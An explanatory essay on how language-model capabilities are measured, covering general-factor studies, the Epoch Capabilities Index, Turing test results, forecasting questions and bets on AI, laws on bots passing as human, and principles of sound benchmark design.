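In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people have a general factor of intelligence, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A general factor is a single score that accounts for much of the variation across a set of tests. Researchers calculate it from test results by finding the weighted combination of tests that best captures how the test-takers differ. It doesn't have to correspond to any single thing inside a person or a machine.

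In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of analysis to language models, which had previously been too few for it to work. The three factors they found were reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). These factors were related. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

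Later studies found a single dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 10 common benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used five. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more varied set.

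| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | All with at least 8 scores | At least 18 | About 50% |

The share falls as the number of tests rises, as one would expect, since a few similar exams have more in common than a wide assortment, though the studies also used different models and methods. Even half is a large share. In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 60%, so the abilities of language models seem to be about as closely correlated as ours. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in Danish, with one dominant dimension across eight tests.

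Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić and Gignac found one, but these results conflict less than the *ADELE technical blog* suggests. If models had both a general ability and some more specific ones, we would expect several factors that rise together, as Burnell's three did. Ilić and Gignac also found that one factor alone fitted their data poorly, so they added a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that three components captured about 97% of the variation in public models' scores on standard tests.

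These percentages overstate how much one test reveals about another. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis, the average test had a loading of 0.81, which is its correlation with the general factor. Squaring that gives the 66% in the table. But someone who has seen one test result doesn't know the model's score on the general factor. If two average tests are related only through that factor, their correlation is 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, so one predicts about 43% of the variation in the other.

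Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests. If scores roughly follow bell curves, a model that beats another on one test will also beat it on a second about 77% of the time. The figure is about 80% for two tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and about 75% for tests in different categories. Unrelated tests would give 50%, so a narrow score can be quite good evidence about a different kind of task.

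### Why abilities rise together

Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, but models from the same year may not. In the same way, shoe size predicts reading ability across a whole school, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but it predicts very little within one class. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its correlations.

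This could explain an odd result in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Five of the paper's tests shared 90% of their variation, but scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. MMLU-Pro is also newer, so the models tested on it were probably closer in age and ability.

The reason newer models are better at everything also matters. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and they improve together only because customers want them all and developers pay for that work. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

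Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the variation that the general factor didn't explain. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good at using computers to carry out tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

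The component was only borderline significant, and the weakness in mathematics did not last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. This doesn't settle whether conversational success goes with other abilities, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly.

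Whether the link between conversation and other abilities is deep or contingent matters most for a machine built only to converse. If the link is deep, nobody could make a machine converse very well without also making it good at much else. If it is contingent, somebody could, and the correlations would not reveal this because they come from models whose developers were trying to improve everything. The most successful programs in the Loebner contests came from builders who worked on little besides conversation, and the programs' other abilities did not improve along with it. Conversational success is much better evidence of general ability in a language model that a general-purpose developer has merely prompted to chat.

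### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To find out whether humanlike conversation rises with other abilities, we need a measure of those abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, using models that took more than one test to link the scales.

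Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 0.5.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, five extra points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, by METR's measure. To illustrate the scale, GPT-4o scored 6% on a mock version of a US mathematics competition for strong secondary-school pupils, while LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 10%, GPT-4.5 38% and GPT-5 91%.

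One number can't describe everything a model does. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* points out that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, which makes it difficult to place people and models on a single scale. This is a problem for anyone who expects a model that talks like a lawyer to have a lawyer's other skills. The general factor describes how models differ from one another, and a model may have a very different mix of strengths from a person with the same average score.

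Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such an index measures something related to capability but not capability itself, and that equal gains in score need not reflect equal improvements in capability. If so, the exact number of points between two models is not very informative. Their ranking is less controversial, at least when the gap is as wide as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Win rates beside capability scores

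The five tests behind the 90% figure measure whether a model can give correct facts, solutions and working programs, not whether it seems human. The ECI also leaves out rankings based on people's votes, because it can only use scores between 0 and 1. So the studies that found a general factor don't show whether the ability to pass a Turing test is part of it.

No study here has estimated the Turing test's loading on the general factor, which would require many models to play under the same conditions. If the loading were 0.8, like an ordinary benchmark's, models' win rates would predict about 42% of the variation in their scores on a typical test, but only about 6% if it were 0.3.

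The table gives a few comparisons between win rates in the San Diego experiments and index scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Machine | ECI | Plain prompt, 5 minutes | Persona prompt, 5 minutes | Persona prompt, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 36% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | About 129 | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
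| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 128 | 38% | 56% | 56% |

GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-5's 59% come from different studies, with different time limits and participants, so they don't show that a more capable model is worse at seeming human. LLaMa played in both studies, so it offers a rough common reference. Among the Prolific workers, GPT-4.5's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than LLaMa's in the short games, and GPT-5's was four points higher in the long ones. The difference between those two leads could easily be due to chance.

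Comparisons within a study are safer, and they give mixed results. In the short games, GPT-4.5 clearly did better than LLaMa with the persona prompt, as its index score would suggest, but no better with the plain prompt. GPT-4o and LLaMa had almost the same index score, but LLaMa won nearly twice as often with the plain prompt. GPT-5 scored 22 points higher than LLaMa on the index, and 91% to LLaMa's 10% on the mathematics test. But its win rate in the long games was less than four percentage points higher, with a plausible range from seven points lower to 15 higher.

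Older two-party tests give the objection some support. When given a persona, GPT-4o had the highest pass rate, followed by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5, the same order as on the index. But three models would match the index's order by chance one time in six.

Prompting a model to adopt a persona changed its win rate more than any difference in capability did, raising GPT-4.5's by 37 percentage points. Without a persona, GPT-4o won about as often as ELIZA.

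Jones and Bergen found that many judges who thought ELIZA was human did so because it didn't fit their idea of an AI, which helps explain its score. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". The most common reason for a verdict, given in 27% of cases, was the witness's style of writing, such as a typing error. Judges were unusually accurate when they picked a witness as human because it didn't know something, so a machine that knows a great deal has to hide some of it to pass as human. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Bergen said the traits judges looked for were not "the kinds of math and logic problem-solving intelligence" he thought Turing had in mind.

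Jones and Bergen do not think that the models won by superficial tricks alone. They argue that a machine could fail for a superficial reason, but to win half its games it has to seem more human than the real people it plays against. This is a fair point, and it suggests that winning that often requires a minimum level of ability. ELIZA won 17% of the long games, far fewer than either language model, so a consistent win rate of 50% with these judges is good evidence that a machine is more capable than ELIZA. The comparison between LLaMa and GPT-5 suggests that gains in capability above that minimum add little to the win rate.

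### Picture captions and Blenderbot

Zhang and colleagues report that the ability to imitate people had "minimal correlation" with the usual measures of AI performance. This finding comes from systems that write captions for pictures, so it is only indirect evidence about conversation. The researchers chose captioning because it has accepted scores, BLEU and CIDEr, which measure how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote for the same picture.

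The captioning system GIT got better caption scores than BLIP, but people more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones. GIT and a third system, ClipCap, had different caption scores but were about equally easy to detect overall. In another example, GPT-4 described a photograph accurately but missed part of what made it striking to people.

The caption result is weak evidence about conversation because it covers only a few systems and one task. BLEU and CIDEr are also imperfect measures of ability, since a correct caption can score badly if it uses unusual words. These flaws may partly explain the low correlation.

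In the same study, Meta's chatbot Blenderbot was slightly better at imitating humans in conversation than ChatGPT-3.5, which was far more useful for other work. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise machine-written sentences. Blenderbot was the easiest model for the classifier to detect but the hardest for human judges. How humanlike a model seems therefore depends on the judge, so even "humanlike" isn't a single quality that a model has more or less of.

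### A test that no longer separates models

Epoch AI notes that when scores on a test get close to 0% or 100%, models with very different abilities get similar results, so a test that has tracked ability for years can stop doing so. GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, reached this point early. GPT-4 scored 92% on it in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini scored 91% in 2024. Researchers call such a test saturated and usually replace it with a harder one. On the mock competition, GPT-4 scored 1%, which left plenty of room for later models to improve.

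A three-party Turing test reaches its ceiling at a win rate of 50%, when judges can't do better than chance at telling the machine from a person. The machine has then matched people, which is all Turing's criterion requires. Its win rate can go higher, as GPT-4.5's did, but a machine that reasons twice as well won't necessarily seem more human.

Jones and Bergen reported in March 2025 that GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test. Early that year, the best score by any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, was about 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A model that can do this is far more capable than one that fails most exam questions, though the progress can't be measured exactly because the black hole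 problems weren't part of the exam.

A Turing test could not have shown this progress. If someone now prompts Claude Fable 5.2 to play a slangy 19-year-old and it passes, the result will be the same as GPT-4.5's, from a time when the best models could answer about one exam question in twelve. A person who had watched only Turing tests would have seen one machine pass in 2025 and another in 2026, and might have concluded that little had changed in between and expected too little of the newer model.

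Experimenters could make the Turing test harder by using expert judges or letting it run for hours. Systems that now score near the maximum would then have room to improve. The harder test would not necessarily measure general capability better, since experts might identify the machine by traits that reveal little about its abilities, such as its punctuation.

### Which narrow scores predict broadly

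Some narrow tests predict performance on other tests well. In Epoch AI's analysis, the tests with the largest weights in the general factor included GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), Aider polyglot (editing programs in several languages) and the mock mathematics competition. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a combined mathematics score had the highest loading, at 0.96, and the lowest loading was 0.64. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had a smaller weight in Epoch AI's analysis, probably because most models of the time scored near zero on it.

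Even a good predictor can be far off for a particular model. Falcon-180B, InternLM-20B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B all have index scores of about 113 or 114, but they scored 54%, 63% and 84% on GSM8K. Someone who saw only these arithmetic results would expect Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to be much more capable than Falcon-180B.

A score also becomes less useful when developers optimise for it. Epoch AI warns that developers can inflate a model's index score by training it to do well on particular tests. Scores based on approval are at least as vulnerable. Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, but the public version has an index score of about 133, roughly level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released almost a year earlier.

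A narrow score is therefore most useful when the test has right answers, the model scores in the middle of the range, and its developers didn't prepare it for that test. It also helps to compare the model with others of the same kind and age. A short Turing test of a model with a persona prompt doesn't meet the first three conditions, because judges have no right answers to mark, the best models have already passed, and someone wrote the prompt for this one task.

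The weakness is in what the judge scores, so an ordinary conversation can still provide good evidence of a model's other abilities. Someone could give a model fifty unfamiliar science problems in a chat window and mark the answers. Even if the model sounded like a machine throughout, its score would be far better evidence of what else it could do than a verdict that it seemed human.

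## Forecasts and laws that refer to conversation tests

A forecast needs an event that somebody can check, and for decades the obvious event for human-level AI was passing a Turing test. Several bets and forecasts still depend on such a test. Some recent laws also depend on whether people mistake a machine for a person, which is much closer to what a Turing test measures than human-level AI is.

### The bet for 2029

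In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out in full, are far more demanding than those of the San Diego experiments. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per witness. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a session has at least three trials. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

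1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the four witnesses from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition protects against trusting judges who call everyone human. But a perfect imitator could still fail a trial by bad luck, because judges who can't tell the witnesses apart will sometimes rank it near the bottom. The rules don't specify how many trials in a session the computer has to pass. They allow sessions before the final one in 2029, and Kurzweil wins if the computer passes any one of them. A machine with a 10% chance of passing each session would have a 27% chance of passing at least one of three.

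Kurzweil argued, much like Dennett, that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without human-level intelligence. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the US college entrance exam, but not fooling a smart judge determined to expose it. He thought most human knowledge came from having a body and feelings, and that nobody had written it down, so a machine could not learn it from books.

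Kurzweil expected engineers to build conversational machines by copying the brain, perhaps with the help of scanners the size of blood cells. Language models instead learnt mostly from text, which Kapor thought wouldn't be enough. Their success in short tests counts against Kapor's argument, but he did not have in mind judges like the San Diego students, who made small talk.

Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor is still open. When the organisers of the 2014 contest announced that Eugene Goostman had passed, Kurzweil did not claim to have won, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). Tests run by other people may not count, because Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* specifies that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can decide it.

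Forecasters disagree about who will win. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users answering Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025. A month later, traders in two markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money, gave him 52% and 55% (Manifold, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*). Traders may be reluctant to tie up their play money for four years, which would make those prices less informative, but a gap of 30 percentage points is large for such a carefully specified event.

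### Two definitions of general AI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a single system would be able to do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner contest's silver prize.
- Score highly on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
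- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the first condition is the hardest, because it is the only one in which an opponent can look for the system's weak points. It also describes the contest's 2018 format, in which four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning a program and a person. A program needed to fool half of the judges to win silver.

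With only four judges, luck matters a lot. If judges could do no better than guess, a machine would fool at least two of them, and so win silver, 69% of the time. If they were as easy to fool as the San Diego judges, GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt would win silver about 94% of the time, and ELIZA about 23%. A single silver medal would therefore be weak evidence that a machine could pass "reliably".

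A second Metaculus question, about "general" AI, requires a two-hour test in which the witnesses can also send images and audio. Judges must ask difficult questions that favour people and try to unmask the machine. The system must also have general robotic capabilities. But one well-designed demonstration is enough for the conversation test, according to the terms reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Under the same terms, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the question can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers.

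A third question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), has the strictest conversation test and no other requirements. The judges and human witnesses must understand how current AI systems fail. The table shows Metaculus forecasts for all three questions.

| Question | Conversation test | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Date of forecast |
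|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Loebner silver | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | October 2026 |
| General AI | Two hours, adversarial, with images and audio | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | October 2026 |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Judges and witnesses who know AI well | May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 | October 2025 |

In October 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI was October 2027. Forecasters therefore expected a system to pass the Loebner test and three other tests about a year and a half before any system passed just the strictest conversation test. Someone who reads only that "experts expect AI to pass the Turing test" in a certain year would miss this gap.

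### When the wording decides the outcome

Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, thinks three of the four conditions in the weakly general question have been met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credits GPT-4.5 with meeting the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which leaves only the video game.

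Those are three different models, and the question requires a single system. It is also doubtful that GPT-4.5 passed the right kind of test. Metaculus administrators interpret the Loebner condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, partly because contestants in past finals faced Winograd schemas. The San Diego games don't fit that interpretation because they were short and used ordinary judges.

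If the administrators had accepted any published pass, a model that needed a persona prompt to succeed would have met the conversation condition in 2025. They would then have credited it with reliably imitating people under hard questioning, which nobody had tested. The other three conditions make such a mistake less serious, because a machine built only to chat would fail them. But all four tasks are short, and a system could do them all and still be unable to finish a week's work.

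Metaculus's stronger question may have a similar problem. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the Metaculus question would resolve because of a system that the market's creator would not call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Only seven people had traded, so the number means little, but the market shows that at least some forecasters distinguish between the event they are forecasting and the ability they care about.

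Others expected the two to happen close together. On Metaculus, 41 forecasters expected AGI to follow the "silver" Turing test by a median of 1.33 years, which would be about July 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's result in March 2025. Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, so we can't use their statements to judge whether the 41 forecasters were right.

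Strict wording can cause the opposite problem, in which a very capable system never meets the condition. A commercial model may reveal that it is a machine by refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon, and its developer has little reason to build a version that pretends to be human for two hours. The condition also can't be met if nobody runs the test. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, years after the contest had ended.

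This may explain an odd change in one popular forecast. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's *AGI When?* market expected an AI to become capable of passing a "high quality, adversarial" Turing test in 2031. By May 2026, they expected this in 2046, although models had improved enormously. Commenters there worried that nobody would build a machine for the test or run the test. A reader who took the market's title literally would have concluded that traders now expected general AI 15 years later than before.

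Gary Marcus, who criticised the Goostman announcement, has preferred to bet on lists of tasks. He challenged Elon Musk to bet on one such list, and other people raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not answer (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). One task was to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Claude Fable 5.2's formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is this kind of work, but one proof, however hard, doesn't show that a model can handle arbitrary ones.

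Marcus and Brundage later bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel will decide, so disputes over wording are still possible. But if Marcus loses, it will at least be clear which tasks AI can do.

### Forecasts that were too slow, and too fast

The best-known scored forecasts of AI progress were too pessimistic about mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute later reported that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

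The tournament also asked about a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other requirements. The olympiad forecast could be scored within three years, but there is still no suitable test for scoring the forecast about this system. Before the 2025 competition, however, traders in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* debated whether an olympiad result would count if somebody tested a new model on the problems after the event.

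Forecasters also expected AI to do well on ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, later than it did. The median forecast for Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was July 2026, but the question resolved in December 2024. Only four people took part, so this is a much weaker example.

AI experts may have underestimated the pace of progress on video games as well. In a 2016 survey, they estimated when an AI could beat professional game testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. DeepMind announced in 2020 that its Agent57 had beaten a human baseline at the 57 games researchers usually use. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) concluded that this probably met the survey's description, after considering whether the baseline represented professional testers, whether 57 games counted as "all", and whether the system had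 used game-specific knowledge.

Forecasts that overestimated AI progress are also easy to find. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked for the best score that a model without built-in knowledge of Montezuma's Revenge would achieve on the game by February 2023. The median forecast was 1.08 million points, and the result was 43,791, about 1/25 of that. In October 2025, Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* gave a 76% chance that this would happen that year. Manifold resolved the question as "no" in December, following the judgment of the Forbes writer who had made the prediction.

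The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved both earlier and later. The Decoder reported that it was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and then January 2026. That last date has passed, and the question is still unresolved. Forecasters who chose January 2026 were technically too optimistic, even though AI had by then far exceeded the mathematics the question requires. Such a forecast can be wrong because of one unmet condition, in which case the error is weak evidence about AI progress in general.

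### What changed forecasters' minds in November 2026

Several prominent forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, and none cited how humanlike AI sounds as a reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, said it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence for the change was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

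The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a different reason in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

These forecasts also generalise from narrow evidence. Progress in mathematics could be faster than progress in research, for instance, because a computer can check a proof, while a research idea may take months to evaluate. One laboratory may also not be typical of others. But speeding up AI research is much closer to replacing AI researchers than chatting is, and solving an open problem requires reasoning that a judge in a Turing test rarely asks for.

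### Laws about bots that pass for people

For some legal purposes, seeming human is what matters. California's bot law, SB 1001, has applied since July 2019. It forbids people to use an undisclosed bot, intelligent or not, to deceive someone in California online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and includes a condition close to a Turing test. If a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must clearly say that it is not. Operators must always give this notice to users they know are minors, and repeat it at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

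Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but didn't delay this one.

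A Turing test can provide useful evidence under such laws, and the features that make it a poor test of general capability often help here. A fraudster can also use a persona prompt, so GPT-4.5's win rate with one is more relevant to the risk of impersonation than its win rate without one. Restricting the topic can also be realistic, because a bot that sells insurance only has to pass for a person who sells insurance.

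The three-party format is less realistic than the two-party one, because people online usually deal with one account at a time and have no human beside it for comparison. They also don't expect a test, whereas judges who know that a machine may be present are on their guard. Nobody warned the judges in Wellyanto and colleagues' experiment, and most of them never suspected a machine. Ordinary Turing tests may therefore underestimate how often a bot would deceive people in daily life. A regulator could get a better estimate by letting volunteers use a service normally and asking them afterwards whom they thought they had been talking to.

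Even a good estimate would not settle every legal question, because neither California's "reasonable person" standard nor the EU's "obvious" standard sets a pass rate. Some test judges have mistaken even ELIZA for a human, and a court would have to decide whether they were being unreasonable.

Laws about dangerous AI apply based on training computation, developer revenue or model capabilities rather than conversation tests. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold. The EU imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

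Computing power and revenue are only rough measures of danger, since a small company might train a dangerous model efficiently. But a developer can calculate both without asking anyone to judge a conversation, and neither depends on a persona prompt. A model that openly says it is an AI would fail every Turing test but could still help somebody make a weapon. ELIZA would fall far below any threshold for computing power or revenue, even though it could deceive a lonely user.

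With disclosure, people know that they are talking to an AI, but they can still misjudge what it can do because it is fluent.

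## Test designs that forecasters and policymakers can rely on

A forecaster learns most from a test that generally capable machines usually pass and narrow ones usually fail. The test must also measure the ability it is named after, a property called construct validity. A reasoning test lacks it if a model can get a high score by remembering the answers. One check, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is whether its scores correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities.

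Many published tests come with little evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the papers offered any such evidence. That figure is approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately.

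### Choosing the tasks

A score applies only to tasks like those in the test. The tester has to say which tasks the score is meant to describe, such as all the requests a bank's customers made by chat last year, and then sample from them at random. Random sampling prevents anyone from choosing tasks that suit the machine.

Only 17% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling. Many used whatever questions were easy to get. For example, several benchmarks reuse problems from a US mathematics competition that bans calculators. These problems have numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle less convenient numbers.

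Random sampling is difficult because the tester needs access to real tasks, which companies often keep private. A random sample also contains many routine requests and few of the rare ones where a mistake would be serious. The tester can include extra rare cases and give each one less weight in the average.

The developer must not know the questions in advance. In December 2025, Princeton University removed one agent's results from its leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline*, a test of airline customer service, because the examples given to the agent included test questions. Keeping questions private reduces this risk. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, added a benchmark with a private test set to its index in September 2026. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Researchers found many faulty tasks in the TAU-bench family because its questions were public.

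### Examiners and comparisons

Skilled examiners look for weaknesses that ordinary conversation would not reveal. In the Finnish Turing test, judges seemed to do best when they relied on what they knew about language models, but they did this in only 24 of 178 rounds. Experts are expensive, and a tester who wants to measure capability should pay them for finding tasks that the machine gets wrong, rather than for identifying it as a machine.

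A control bot costs little and shows whether a test is too easy, for practical tasks as well as conversation. In a banking test described below, the average success rate fell to about 2% when the researchers took away the documents that agents needed. The rate wasn't zero because two of the 97 tasks only checked whether agents made things up when information was missing. As in a Turing test, a fluent but weaker model makes a better control than a program like ELIZA.

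Giving people the same test can reveal whether it is so badly made that nobody could do well on it. Their results also provide a baseline for interpreting the machine's score, as the rate at which real people are judged human does in a two-party Turing test. About a third of the benchmarks in the review included a human comparison. These comparisons cost more for longer tasks, and the people need the same information and incentive to do well as the machine.

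### Fixing the rules and reporting every attempt

Researchers who preregister a study publish their predictions, pass mark and planned analysis before collecting data, so they can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result. The main drawback is some lost flexibility, though researchers can still report unexpected findings if they label them as such.

Testers should also report every prompt and version they tried, along with runs that crashed or produced nothing, so that readers can allow for selection effects. Companies may not want to reveal their failures, and a full record can run to thousands of conversations, but without it even an honestly reported score can be badly wrong.

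This happened with tau-bench, the family of tests that includes the airline test. Its software treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and left the attempt out of the score if the fault persisted. When Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) counted these attempts as failures in *J-tau*, the airline score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 93.3% to 28.7%. Strong models' scores changed much less because those models rarely gave empty replies.

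### How many games are enough

Small samples can make a machine look more humanlike than it is. For a share *p* measured over *n* independent games, the usual 95% interval is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The Finnish judges were right in 17 of 36 games, or 47%. The formula gives an interval from about 31% to 64%. Judges might be unable to detect the machine, or they might be able to detect it 60% of the time.

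Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the machine would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. With 36 games and a standard two-sided test, judges would have to be right at least 25 times to do significantly better than chance. Judges who could detect the machine 60% of the time would reach 25 in only about 16% of such experiments. In the other 84%, the machine would pass or do even better. Under this rule, a smaller experiment is easier for the machine to pass.

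A better rule sets a limit in advance and requires the whole confidence interval for the judges' accuracy to fall below it. Suppose the limit is 55%. With 400 games, the interval extends about five points either side of the result, so the machine would just pass if judges were right 50% of the time. Halving the interval takes four times as many games.

Careful games also need many people. Temtsin and colleagues recruited 210 participants for 84 games but had to exclude ten games, which left 185 people in 74 games. At two people per game, 400 games between a person and a machine would need 800 participants.

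Using each judge several times is cheaper, but each game provides less information because a judge who misses the machine once is more likely to miss it again. If each judge plays *m* games and the correlation between the results of any two of them is ρ, the equivalent number of independent games is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With four games per judge and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 games provide about as much information as 770 independent ones.

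### Succeeding every time

An average success rate can hide how unreliable a system is when it repeats a task. A system that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). For a company that handles thousands of similar requests, consistency matters more than one impressive success.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to testing customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, following a description, hidden from the agent, of who the customer is and what they want. The agent reads the company's rules, talks to the customer, and can look up or change records in a database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money.

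At the end, the software checks whether the database is exactly as it should be and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. An agent that cancels the wrong order scores zero, however pleasant the conversation was. The rules also require the agent to ask the customer to confirm a return before making it, but an agent that skips this step can still get full marks if the return is correct.

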